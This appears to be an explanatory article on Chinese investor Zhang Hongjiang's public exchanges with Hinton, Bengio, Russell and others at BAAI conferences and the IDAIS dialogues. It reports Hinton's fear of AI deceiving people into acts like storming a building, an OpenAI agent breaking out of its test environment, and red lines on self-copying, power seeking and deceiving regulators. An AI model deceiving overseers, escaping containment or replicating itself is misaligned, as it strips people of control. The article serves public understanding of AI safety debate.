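# Zhang Hongjiang's public exchanges with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other Western AI researchers

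## Zhang, the Western researchers and the two settings in which they met

Zhang Hongjiang is a Chinese computer scientist and former software executive who is now a venture investor. He was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI, or Zhiyuan in Chinese), a research institute that opened in 2018 and holds a large yearly conference. Since 2023 he has had repeated exchanges, some of them public, with Western scientists who warn about the dangers of AI, above all Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

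Zhang and the Western researchers have met in two settings. One is BAAI's conference, where speakers address an audience. The other is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), closed meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that end in a signed public statement. Any account of what they said to one another has to distinguish the two, because the signed statement is the only record of a closed meeting, whereas the conference talks are themselves on record.

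### Zhang's career

Zhang received his doctorate in electrical engineering from the Technical University of Denmark in 1991 and became known for his work in multimedia computing, which uses computers to analyse and search images and video. He worked at the National University of Singapore and then, from 1995, at HP Labs in Silicon Valley. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?* (2024), by Bit Wise, the pseudonym of a writer for the newsletter ChinaTalk, recounts that he returned to China in 1999 and helped to set up Microsoft's business there. He was a founding member of Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and rose to chief technology officer of its Asia-Pacific research and development group.

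In 2011 he left to run Kingsoft, a Chinese software company, and founded its cloud computing arm. He retired from both at the end of 2016 and joined Source Code Capital, a Beijing venture capital firm with a stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. By the time BAAI opened, he had spent more than twenty years in foreign institutions or managing researchers in Beijing for an American one, which probably largely explains why he became a go-between. The US National Academy of Engineering elected him a foreign member in 2022.

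China's science minister and the mayor of Beijing attended the opening of BAAI on 14 November 2018, according to Peking University's *Professor Huang Tiejun becomes the first dean of Beijing Academy* (2018). Zhang chaired the board. Huang, a computer scientist at Peking University, ran the institute as its first dean and later succeeded Zhang as chair.

That handover most likely took place in early 2024, around February, though the date has to be inferred from several sources. Zhang was still chairman in December 2021. Two years later, for a conference in Singapore, SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023) called him chairman of BAAI in its heading and chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee in the text below. According to LabIndex, an anonymous online index of AI laboratories, Huang moved from director to board chairman in 2024, and Wang Zhongyuan succeeded him as director that February. In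 May 2024 the biography in Asia Tech x Singapore's *Dr Zhang Hongjiang* (2024) referred to Zhang's chairmanship in the past tense, and in June Huang presided over the BAAI conference as chairman, according to Synced (2024), an AI news site. If the early 2024 date is right, Zhang was still the host institute's chairman at the June 2023 conference, but held an advisory post and an honorary title during most of the later exchanges.

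The title "founding chairman" has caused some confusion. In September 2026 the business news service Yicai Global wrote in *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* that Zhang "still serves as its founding chairman". The title means that he once held the post. Huang opened the June 2026 conference as chairman of the board, according to an announcement on the investor site Barchart (2026). Zhang works as an investment partner at Source Code Capital, the position Yicai listed first. He therefore has something of an interest in the AI industry when he talks about it, though hardly more than a researcher employed by a laboratory does.

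### The Beijing Academy and its conferences before 2023

BAAI is a non-profit institute that receives money from the Beijing city government. Its founding members were AI companies, universities and research institutes. It builds its own large models, including WuDao 2.0, which in 2021 had 1.75 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). That was ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, although a parameter count is a poor guide to quality. BAAI also releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and which nobody can withdraw after release. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it, alleging that BAAI developed technology for military purposes.

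The first conference opened in Beijing on 31 October 2019 and ran for two days. The fullest account is Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a Chinese news report. More than 1,500 researchers came, with over 100 invited experts from China and six other countries. A vice-mayor told them that the city strongly supported BAAI, and Huang said that the institute had already set up a centre for AI ethics and safety. Some of the foreign guests came through an academic advisory committee that BAAI had just formed, whose seven members included the American computer scientists John Hopcroft and Michael Jordan and the British chip designer Steve Furber. The committee, which Zhang later chaired, held its first meeting during the conference, and its members gave talks.

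Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, gave the official line at the opening session in 2019, saying that "strong" AI was still fairly remote. Strong AI is close to what people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that equals or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Li warned against "deifying" the technology, by which he meant expecting strong AI soon and therefore fearing it. Less than four years later, scientists with more or less that fear spoke at the same conference.

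Zhang presided over the opening session of the 2019 conference, where Christopher Manning, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory, and Zhou Bowen, then a vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, held an on-stage dialogue on the future of language processing. Zhang's known role at these early conferences was as host, and there is no known on-stage dialogue between him and Hinton, Bengio or Russell before 2023.

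In June 2020 the conference moved online and ran for four days. It drew five winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, among them Judea Pearl and Alan Kay. Meituan Technology Team's *2020 Beijing Zhiyuan AI Conference* lists AI safety as a subject of its plenary discussions. The 2022 edition was also online, with more than 200 experts. Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *2022 BAAI Conference Kicks Off* (2022) names the cryptographer Adi Shamir and the neuroscientist Karl Friston. So BAAI could attract famous Western scientists before the argument about AI risk became prominent in the press. Most of those named had come for causal inference, cryptography, statistics or neuroscience.

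### Hinton, Bengio and Russell by mid-2023

Hinton, of the University of Toronto, and Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for the neural network research behind present-day AI. Both began warning publicly about AI late in their careers. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers, having decided that machines might overtake human intelligence much sooner than he had thought. Bengio had signed an open letter that March asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

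Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the standard textbook on AI and had been making his case about alignment for years. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers and users intend. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective to optimise. If the objective is slightly wrong, a capable machine will pursue the wrong thing and has a reason to resist correction, which would stop it from reaching its goal. Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want, so that it has a reason to ask and to let them switch it off. He took this argument to a Chinese audience before the dialogues began. Tsinghua IIIS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the announcement of a talk at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes uncertainty over objectives as part of his proposed programme for "provably safe" systems.

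Russell also signed the March letter. At the end of May 2023, all three men signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

### How an IDAIS meeting works

Bengio, Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the last two both of Tsinghua, convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 31 October 2023. Zhang Hongjiang took part and signed, but he was not a convener. The second meeting was in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. BAAI initiated it, and Zhang Hongjiang and Bengio co-chaired it, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024). (The English text translates BAAI's Chinese name, Zhiyuan, literally as "Institute of Wisdom".) Later meetings took place in Venice in September 2024 and Shanghai in July 2025, each with local partners.

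The Beijing meeting followed the usual format. About thirty experts met behind closed doors. On the first day they presented safety research to each other and discussed possible forms of regulation, which led to a consensus statement proposing red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that no AI system should be allowed to have. On the second day they took the statement to senior Chinese officials and company heads. In Venice, a group of policymakers, along with the former Irish president Mary Robinson, joined on the second day for the same purpose.

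The public gets a short summary, the text in English and Chinese, and the names of the signatories, while the debate over the wording remains private. Bit Wise writes that Zhang and two other Chinese participants, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, "drafted" the Beijing statement with their Western colleagues, but it does not attribute any particular sentence to Zhang.

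The organiser is the Safe AI Forum, which Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) explains that it began in 2023 as a project legally housed within FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and has since become an independent non-profit. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the forum's board. Its traceable funding comes from American philanthropy. Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, and the grants database Longterm Wiki's *Safe AI Forum* records support for operating expenses from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. The forum says that it accepts no money from corporate AI laboratories, but their employees do sign the dialogues' statements, including Li Hang in Beijing and Sam Bowman of Anthropic in Venice.

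### Two men named Zhang

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) and Zhang Ya-Qin (张亚勤) are easy to confuse. Both are former Microsoft executives who worked on digital video and signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements. They were also both at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory in its first years, where Zhang Ya-Qin became managing director and Zhang Hongjiang was an assistant managing director.

Their careers since Microsoft distinguish the two men. Zhang Ya-Qin was president of the search company Baidu from 2014 to 2019 and has led Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR) since 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Ya-Qin*. Zhang Hongjiang is associated with Kingsoft and Source Code Capital, and has chaired BAAI. A Tsinghua affiliation does not reliably identify either man, because Zhang Hongjiang became a visiting professor at Zhang Ya-Qin's institute in December 2021, according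 to Tsinghua AIR's *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (2021). Attendance at a BAAI conference does not either, since China Policy's *Beijing Academy of AI annual conference* lists Zhang Ya-Qin among the guests in 2023. A remark at one of these events attributed only to "Zhang" therefore cannot be used as evidence of either man's views.

### What each kind of record can prove

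An on-stage dialogue is the best evidence of disagreement, because speakers can answer objections on the spot. A panel in Beijing in late March 2024 is a good example, even though everyone on it was Chinese. Li Hang argued that small specialised models could match a large general one at a narrow task, and for less money. Zhang said flatly that he disagreed, and cited what happened to translation software after ChatGPT as proof. Both men had signed the IDAIS statement earlier that month, and a reader could not have guessed from it that they disagreed on this point.

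A joint statement is firm evidence of what each signatory was willing to accept in public. Because the signatories had to agree on one wording, it probably understates what the boldest of them wanted. It also cannot show who argued for a clause or who gave way. If Zhang and Hinton both sign a statement that sets a red line, they may still support it for different reasons and with very different degrees of alarm.

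Hinton and Russell gave separate talks about AI risk at BAAI's 2023 conference. The talks are good evidence of their own views and of what the organisers wanted an audience to hear, but they do not show that Zhang agreed with either man or discussed the subject with him.

When Zhang is interviewed alone, he can choose his emphasis without having to satisfy a co-signatory or being corrected by an opponent, but a journalist selects and often translates what he says. In one such interview, with Yicai in September 2026, he discussed an OpenAI agent, an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, which had broken out of its test environment that July. The interview is strong evidence that he worries about such systems, but it is no evidence that he was replying to Hinton or Bengio.

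At the March 2024 panel, Zhang said he had once heard "at a closed-door AI meeting" that 95 per cent of research and development spending on nuclear plant equipment goes into safety. The figure had surprised him, and he asked whether AI shouldn't devote at least 10 or 15 per cent. He named neither the meeting nor the speaker. He may have heard it at the Beijing dialogue, which had ended only weeks before, and perhaps from a Western colleague, but his remark doesn't establish either. He was still using the comparison in 2026, when he told Yicai that most research money for nuclear plants now goes to safety.

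## The Beijing Academy conference of June 2023

BAAI held its fifth annual conference in Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district on 9 and 10 June 2023, though China Policy gives a third day. Zhang was probably in his last year as the institute's chairman. More than 200 scholars and practitioners took part, some of them online. At the opening, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, suggested that ChatGPT would bring a "new industrial revolution", according to *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, Chinese coverage translated by the Washington think tank CSIS. Four years earlier, another vice-minister, Li Meng, had warned the same conference against "deifying" AI.

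A forum on AI safety and alignment ran throughout the second day. Besides Hinton and Russell, the Western speakers with well-known positions on AI risk were OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. Tegmark had co-founded the Future of Life Institute and started the March petition for a six-month pause. LeCun thought that careful engineering could deal with the danger.

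| Day | Speaker | Form | Who questioned or answered them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | LeCun | Talk by video | Zhu Jun of Tsinghua |
| 9 June | Tegmark | Talk in the hall | Zhang Ya-Qin |
| 10 June, opening | Altman | Talk by video, then questions | Unnamed in press reports |
| 10 June | Russell | Dialogue | Andrew Yao |
| 10 June, close | Hinton | Talk | Unnamed in press reports |

The fullest account of the second day is Synced's *Forefront Dialogues With AI Luminaries Sam Altman, Yann LeCun, and Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), but it does not make clear whether Hinton attended in person. Longport's preview, *2023 Beijing Intelligence Conference* (2023), gives planned start times of 9 am for the forum and 4:40 pm for Hinton. It also lists Zhang Hongjiang as a participant but does not give his role.

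### Altman's session

Altman, who was on a tour of more than 20 countries, appeared on a large screen to loud applause. He predicted that AGI systems might surpass human expertise "in nearly every domain" within a decade, according to *Top scientists call for closer global cooperation in countering AI risks* (2023), a report in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. He cited the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that oversees nuclear power, as a model for managing the risk.

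He made two proposals. Countries should write common standards for powerful systems through a process open to all of them, and they should find ways to verify that others were developing such systems safely. He also wanted laboratories to share more of their safety findings, within the limits of intellectual property, and he recommended work on scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people to supervise other AI systems. (In Synced's text Altman calls for "API governance" and "API safety". He almost certainly said AGI.)

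Zheng's Bloomberg article, *OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman calls on China to help shape AI safety*, quotes Altman's best-known remark: "China has some of the best AI talent in the world." Synced, which places the remark in the question session, has "AI systems" instead of "AI talent" and garbles the rest of the sentence. The compliment was part of Altman's case for recruiting Chinese scientists to work on safety. He argued that aligning advanced systems is so difficult that it needs the best researchers from every country. He also told his questioner that developers have to understand what users in different countries want, and need much more input from them.

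Zheng reports that OpenAI planned to open-source more of its models as part of its safety efforts. Altman gave no date and named no model. The audience had reason to be receptive, since Huang Tiejun, BAAI's director, had announced the open release of the institute's WuDao 3.0 models after the opening ceremony. These included language models with 7 billion and 33 billion parameters. Huang argued that no single institution or company should monopolise the technology.

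Zhang may have put the questions to Altman, but the reports by Synced, Bloomberg and the Global Times do not name the questioner. He is the most likely person because he chaired the host institute and was on the list of participants. But that is a guess based on protocol, and it is not enough to attribute any particular question to him.

### Hinton's "Two Paths to Intelligence"

Hinton had given a lecture with the same title at Cambridge sixteen days earlier. Its starting point, according to the abstract in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), was that digital computers keep software separate from hardware. Manufacturers use a lot of energy and precision to make chips behave identically, so that a program gives the same result on any of them. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron affects another. If the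 machine is destroyed, anyone with a copy of the weights can load them onto a new one. Hinton therefore calls such a model "immortal" in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), the abstract of a talk he gave that November.

The other path, "mortal computation", gives up the separation between software and hardware. A network could run on cheap, low-power analogue hardware and exploit the quirks of its particular piece, much as a brain does. Its weights would then be useless on any other piece, and what it had learned would be lost when the hardware died. Hinton told the Beijing audience that he had begun looking into the idea as a way to run large language models, and especially to train them, with far less power.

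Quirky analogue hardware is difficult to train with the standard method, backpropagation, which passes errors backwards through a network to work out how much each weight contributed to them. This requires an accurate model of what every part of the network computed, and nobody has one for such hardware. Hinton proposed the Forward-Forward algorithm, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward one. The network processes real data in one pass and fake data in the other. Each layer has a "goodness" score, typically the sum of the squares of its neurons' activities, and adjusts its own weights to raise the score for real data and lower it for fake data. These adjustments don't require a model of the rest of the hardware. Hinton reported good results on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which are standard sets of handwritten digits and small photographs. These tasks are much simpler than language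 modelling, and the low-power network with a trillion parameters that he had in mind did not yet exist.

Digital systems have a compensating advantage over the mortal path, because identical copies can pool what they learn. A thousand copies of one model can each read different material and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy benefits from what all of them read. People have to pass on knowledge by talking, and a sentence carries very little information compared with billions of weights. Digital systems can therefore accumulate more knowledge than any single brain can hold, as DigitalRosh's *Two Paths to Intelligence* reports from the Cambridge lecture. In Beijing, Hinton said that superintelligence might arrive much sooner than he used to think.

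Hinton said bad actors would want to use such systems to win wars and manipulate voters (Synced has "electrodes", evidently a mishearing of "electorates"). His greatest worry was that the systems would become extremely good at deceiving people, because then "you can get people to perform whatever actions you like". For example, a system could have a building in Washington invaded without going there, by persuading a crowd that they were saving democracy by storming it. If he is right, keeping a system away from machinery and weapons offers little protection as long as it can talk to people. He could not see how to prevent this. The joint statement of March 2024 later included deception as a red line.

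Hinton said people had one "fairly small" advantage because they, rather than evolution, built AI systems. The systems might therefore lack the competitive, aggressive goals of apes and humans, and people might be able to give them ethical principles. He was nervous because he knew of no case in which something much less intelligent controlled something much more intelligent.

The argument about copies strongly supports the claim that machines could come to know more than people, but it is not evidence about whether they would want control. On that question, Hinton relied on the absence of a precedent, which is suggestive but weaker, since nobody had built anything much more intelligent than people before either.

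Synced names no host for Hinton's session and reports no reply from Zhang.

### Russell and Tegmark

Russell's session was an on-stage dialogue with Andrew Yao, who appears under his Chinese name in Wallstreetcn's *Turing Award winner Yao Qizhi talks with Stuart Russell* (2023). Russell thought that large language models were one piece of the AGI puzzle and that nobody knew which pieces were missing. He said an aircraft engineer can show how a plane's shape and engines keep it in the air, but nobody could do the same for a language model because nobody understood what went on inside it. He was most concerned about competition between companies that had said they would keep building more powerful systems whatever the risk. He thought people might lose control of their future, as gorillas had lost control of theirs to people.

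Yao was more worried about the machines' owners. He said a machine might try to change people's behaviour because its owner wanted it to and had hidden that intention in a complicated program. He thought that people had to sort out their own problems before they could decide how to control AI, and that they should agree on how to govern it before an arms race began.

Tegmark had spoken the day before, and PingWest's *图灵奖得主杨立昆在北京智源大会上分享对人工智能未来的看法* (2023) includes a rough English transcript of his session. He told the audience that uncontrollable superintelligence would kill everyone regardless of who built it first, so the contest was a "suicide race" and China and the West had the same reason to slow down. The pause he wanted covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, so it would mainly have affected a few Western companies. He also played a video of Bengio arguing for better guardrails.

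Tegmark's technical remedy was mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings. In one of his group's experiments, a small network learned to add numbers modulo 59, which works like a clock with 59 hours. The researchers found that it had arranged the numbers in a circle and could now solve sums that were not in its training data. Tegmark hoped to extract such knowledge automatically and rebuild it as software that comes with a proof that it is safe. He argued that even a superintelligence could write the proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Checking is easier, but it is unclear whether anyone can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it.

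Zhang Ya-Qin then joined Tegmark on stage and asked whether the gap between the power of AI and the wisdom to control it had grown since 2017. Tegmark said it had. Asked to rate governments, he put China first on regulation, Europe second and the United States third. The two had also spoken at Tsinghua on 8 June with the Cambridge researcher David Krueger, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Max Tegmark & Professor David Krueger Discuss the Impact and Risks* (2023). So a reference to "Zhang" debating AI risk with Tegmark that week means Zhang Ya-Qin. The transcript does not name the master of ceremonies, who called Zhang Ya-Qin "my old friend". That could describe Zhang Hongjiang, his former colleague at Microsoft, but also many others in Beijing.

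### LeCun's disagreement

Early in his talk on 9 June, LeCun described the defects of language models. They generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 per cent, that is about 37 per cent after 100 tokens and below 1 per cent after 500. Independence is a strong assumption, because a model can notice and correct a mistake. LeCun predicted that within five years, by mid-2028, "nobody in their right mind" would use such models, a prediction that looks poor.

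LeCun spent most of the talk on his proposed alternative, a system that plans. It would use a world model to predict the results of possible actions, score those results with cost functions, and choose the actions with the lowest cost. Engineers could hard-wire some of the costs as safety guardrails. LeCun argued that the system would be controllable and would not want to take over the world, because it would have to satisfy these guardrails every time it acted. He admitted that nobody had built such a system.

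Zhu Jun, a machine learning professor at Tsinghua, asked what would happen if the cost module did not work as its designers specified. LeCun replied that designing it would take careful engineering but was "eminently doable", and that one mistake would not let a system escape. He compared the problem to making jet engines safe. Nobody in 1930 could have said how to do that, because nobody had invented the turbojet, yet people now cross oceans in twin-engine jets. The comparison is a fair objection to anyone who is sure that superintelligence cannot be made safe, but it gives equal reason to doubt LeCun's confidence that it can.

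LeCun and Hinton spoke a day apart at the Beijing conference and did not debate each other there, but their talks conflict over how well people could oversee AI systems. LeCun said that engineers would have to train some of the costs by having "someone or something" rate the system's outputs. A system as good at deception as Hinton feared could mislead the raters, and the guardrail would then reward whatever had fooled them. LeCun assumed that engineers would find such faults before deployment, but Hinton doubted that people could stay in control of something much cleverer than themselves.

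They agreed more about language models than their reputations suggest. If superintelligence turned out to be a language model of the current type, LeCun said, "then of course we should be scared". His optimism depended on a different design replacing current language models.

### The press, and Zhang's remark to WIRED

Zheng's Bloomberg report led with Altman's call for China to help shape AI guardrails. It noted that ChatGPT was unavailable in China and did not mention Zhang, Hinton, Russell or Tegmark. The story spread widely. Caixin Global's *OpenAI's CEO Calls on China to Help Shape AI Safety Guidelines* (2023) is the same text, and Li's *OpenAI CEO* relayed it for the Chinese trade site JW Insights two days later, so neither is an independent source.

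The Wall Street Journal focused more on the conference as a meeting place, judging by the summary in ETCentric's *Altman Calls on China to Participate in Global AI Rulemaking*. About a dozen prominent Americans and Britons took part, alongside speakers from Huawei and iFLYTEK, two Chinese companies under US sanctions. The newspaper put China one to two years behind the United States in generative AI.

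The Global Times also led with cooperation, but blamed Washington's "decoupling" for making it harder. It quoted Tegmark on China's importance but omitted his call for a pause, named Hinton without giving his argument, and left out Altman's promise on open source. It also quoted an unidentified researcher surnamed Zhang, but there is no reason to think this was either of the two men. Other Chinese outlets covered the talks in more depth. Wallstreetcn reported Russell's warning about losing control, and PingWest printed LeCun's whole talk under a Chinese summary that it credited to ChatGPT. The summary covers reasoning and planning but omits his claims about safety.

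Zhang's own comment appeared in WIRED on 15 June. Knight (2023) observed that warnings about extinction can seem hollow when they come from executives building the technology, and that many experts would rather deal with present harms such as bias and misinformation. Zhang, BAAI's chairman, told him that AI researchers in China were also deeply concerned about new capabilities in AI. Zhang gave the interview alone, and he described his colleagues' concern without endorsing Hinton's forecast. He was still willing to tell a foreign reporter that the worry extended beyond the West, four and a half months before he signed the first IDAIS statement.

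## The joint statements from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, 2023 to 2024

Zhang Hongjiang signed the statements from the first three IDAIS meetings, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, in Beijing and in Venice. Over eleven months, the signatories called for red lines in general terms, then listed five, and then proposed a scheme for enforcing them. The evidence is mostly the signed texts, plus press releases from organisers and participants. The signatures in the table come from IDAIS's own list, *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*.

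| | Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Beijing, March 2024 | Venice, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Hongjiang | Attended, signed | Co-chaired, signed | Signed; attendance unclear |
| Bengio | Convened, signed | Co-chaired, signed | Convened, signed |
| Russell | Convened, signed | Took part, signed | Convened, signed |
| Hinton | Did not sign | Took part, perhaps by video; signed | Took part remotely, signed |
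| Tegmark | Attended, signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

### Ditchley Park

The first meeting lasted from 18 to 20 October 2023 and brought together more than 20 scientists and governance experts, according to Tsinghua AIR. The dialogues' website gives the date as 31 October, which is when the statement came out. Only some of those present signed it. Zhang was one of the 19 who did, so he almost certainly attended. His title was already uncertain, since the English list of signatories gives it as BAAI chairman and Tsinghua AIR gives it as BAAI adviser.

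*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's essay for the magazine Noema, mistakenly places this meeting at Bletchley Park. In *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), FAR.AI, which organised the meeting, names the Ditchley Foundation as a partner. Bletchley Park hosted the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened the day after the scientists published their statement.

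The full text is in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release from Russell's research centre at Berkeley. The signatories believed that AI might pose an existential risk "in the coming decades". They wanted governments to require registration of all models above a certain capability, including open-source copies, and to monitor large data centres. They also wanted independent auditors to check the developers of the most advanced models. They called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development money on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in the same proportion.

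At Ditchley, they said that any system that crossed a red line should be shut down immediately, along with every copy of it, but they did not list any red lines. A company could shut down every copy of a model on its own servers, but it is hard to see how anyone could do so with an open-weight model, such as the WuDao 3.0 models that BAAI had released four months earlier.

In the release, Russell put the burden of proof more bluntly than the joint text did, saying that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." The "Prof. Zhang" quoted in the same release on the need for heavy investment in safety is Zhang Ya-Qin, not Zhang Hongjiang.

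Hinton's absence from the list doesn't mean he disagreed. In a paper that same month, he, Bengio, Yao and their co-authors also asked companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Carnegie Endowment).

### The five red lines agreed in Beijing

The second meeting took place at the Aman Summer Palace, a Beijing hotel, and 24 people signed the statement. Two of them, Zhipu AI head Zhang Peng and Li Hang of ByteDance, came from companies building large models. Neither had previously expressed much concern about the most advanced systems, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

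IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines, which the signatories called a partial list and promised to extend:

1. Autonomous replication or improvement: no system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and also new AI systems of similar or greater ability.
2. Power seeking: no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
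3. Assisting weapon development: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
4. Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
5. Deception: no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

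The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system is able to do, so in principle a developer can test for a breach before anything goes wrong. The line on power seeking concerns what a system does, and because it includes the word "unduly", someone has to decide how much influence is too much. The line on deception is narrower than it sounds, and a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not cross it.

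The ban on self-copying and self-improvement shows how much the signatories left open. An agent that copied its weights to an outside server without instructions would clearly breach it, as would a system that could do this but never had. If an engineer told an agent to install a second copy of itself on a new machine, and the agent did all the work, a person would have approved the copy but hardly assisted. On a literal reading, that would also breach the ban, though the signatories probably did not mean to forbid such a routine task.

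"Improve" is harder to define. A system that retrains itself on new data is improving itself by any standard. A system that keeps notes to do better next time, or writes itself a new tool, might be. A model that trains a much weaker one is within the rules, but the signatories gave no test for when two systems have similar abilities. They also did not say whether one approval can cover a year's research programme or whether a person must approve every training run. A laboratory whose agents do much of the work on its next model might comply only if one approval can cover the whole programme.

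A system's ability to copy itself also depends on what it can access. A language model is a set of files, so an agent with access to its own files, a network and a spare computer has most of what it needs. A developer can withhold that access on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can grant it. A strict reading would therefore restrict open-weight models the most, including BAAI's.

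Zhang supported open-source development at the panel in late March 2024, partly because open models are easier for outsiders to inspect. He also wanted every future model to pass a safety certification, according to AI Safety in China. Certification could detect dangerous abilities that a model has on release, but not those that users add afterwards.

### How the signatories meant to enforce the lines

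The signatories wanted countries to immediately start registering models and training runs above set thresholds of capability or compute (the amount of calculation used in training). Registration would let governments identify the most advanced systems within their borders and stop dangerous ones from spreading. National regulators would adopt matching rules, and an international audit would check them. If a country failed the audit, its AI would lose access to global markets. In the longer run, multilateral institutions with enforcement powers would govern AGI development and share its benefits.

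The red lines work only if someone can tell when a system has crossed one, so the signatories asked for practical tests before there was a serious risk of a breach. They recommended investment in red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and in automated evaluation under human oversight. Developers would have to show convincingly, through experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems would not cross the lines. Tegmark had hoped for proofs, the most demanding of these, at BAAI's conference the previous June. It is unclear what a developer would have to prove when a line depends on a term like "unduly".

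The technical programme was more modest, consisting of visiting researchers, conferences and workshops to strengthen the international network of safety researchers. The signatories also repeated the call to spend a third of research and development money on safety, this time addressing it to both developers and government funders.

At the late-March panel, Zhang suggested a lower figure, at least 10 or 15 per cent. Both figures are minimums, so he did not strictly contradict the statement, but his was less than half the figure he had signed. He probably accepted the larger one as part of a package. AI Safety in China nevertheless judged that his remarks that month were probably his strongest public statement on safety. He had mentioned the possibility of human extinction, and at the China Development Forum, a gathering of officials and foreign executives, he called for cooperation between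 governments and scientists to keep AI from crossing red lines.

### Zhang's role, and the meeting with officials

Zhang's title of co-chair and BAAI's credit as initiator both come from Tsinghua AIR. FAR.AI's release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), instead names the Safe AI Forum as host and BAAI as its collaborator. It lists Zhang and Huang Tiejun among the participants and mentions no chairs. The two accounts are compatible if BAAI proposed a Beijing meeting within an existing series. Safe AI Forum's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是"全球公共产品"* (2024) credits Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin with starting the series itself.

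Zhang Hongjiang was a host of the Beijing meeting, and probably an important one, but not a founder of IDAIS. His role fits the assessment in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a study by the American think tank IAPS, that BAAI's main contribution to AI safety has probably been its work on international cooperation. Neither account of the Beijing meeting explains what a co-chair did, so Zhang may have shaped the statement or only kept the speakers to time.

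Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the AI company 01.AI, was among the company heads who joined senior Chinese officials at the second day's meeting. FAR.AI said in its release that the officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. Press reports support the claim that officials met the scientists, but the only source for the enthusiasm is the organisers, who name and quote no official and had an obvious interest in a warm reception. Two weeks later Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister who had opened BAAI's 2023 conference, spoke about AI governance at the China Development Forum. According to AI Safety in China, he announced no new official position.

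### Press coverage of the Beijing meeting

The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks* was probably the report that reached most Western readers. It opened with the signatories' own comparison to Cold War cooperation and said the presence of officials signalled "tacit official endorsement". That is a reasonable inference, since a closed meeting in Beijing with senior officials is unlikely to happen against the government's wishes. But allowing scientists to meet does not mean accepting their proposals. The article covered the red lines on replication, power seeking, weapons and cyberattacks but left out deception, the danger Hinton had stressed most in his Beijing talk. It mentioned neither Zhang nor BAAI.

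DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development 'red lines'* (2024) summarised the red line on replication as a ban on self-improving and self-duplicating AI, but left out the exception for human approval and assistance. Without that exception, the ban would rule out a good deal of ordinary engineering.

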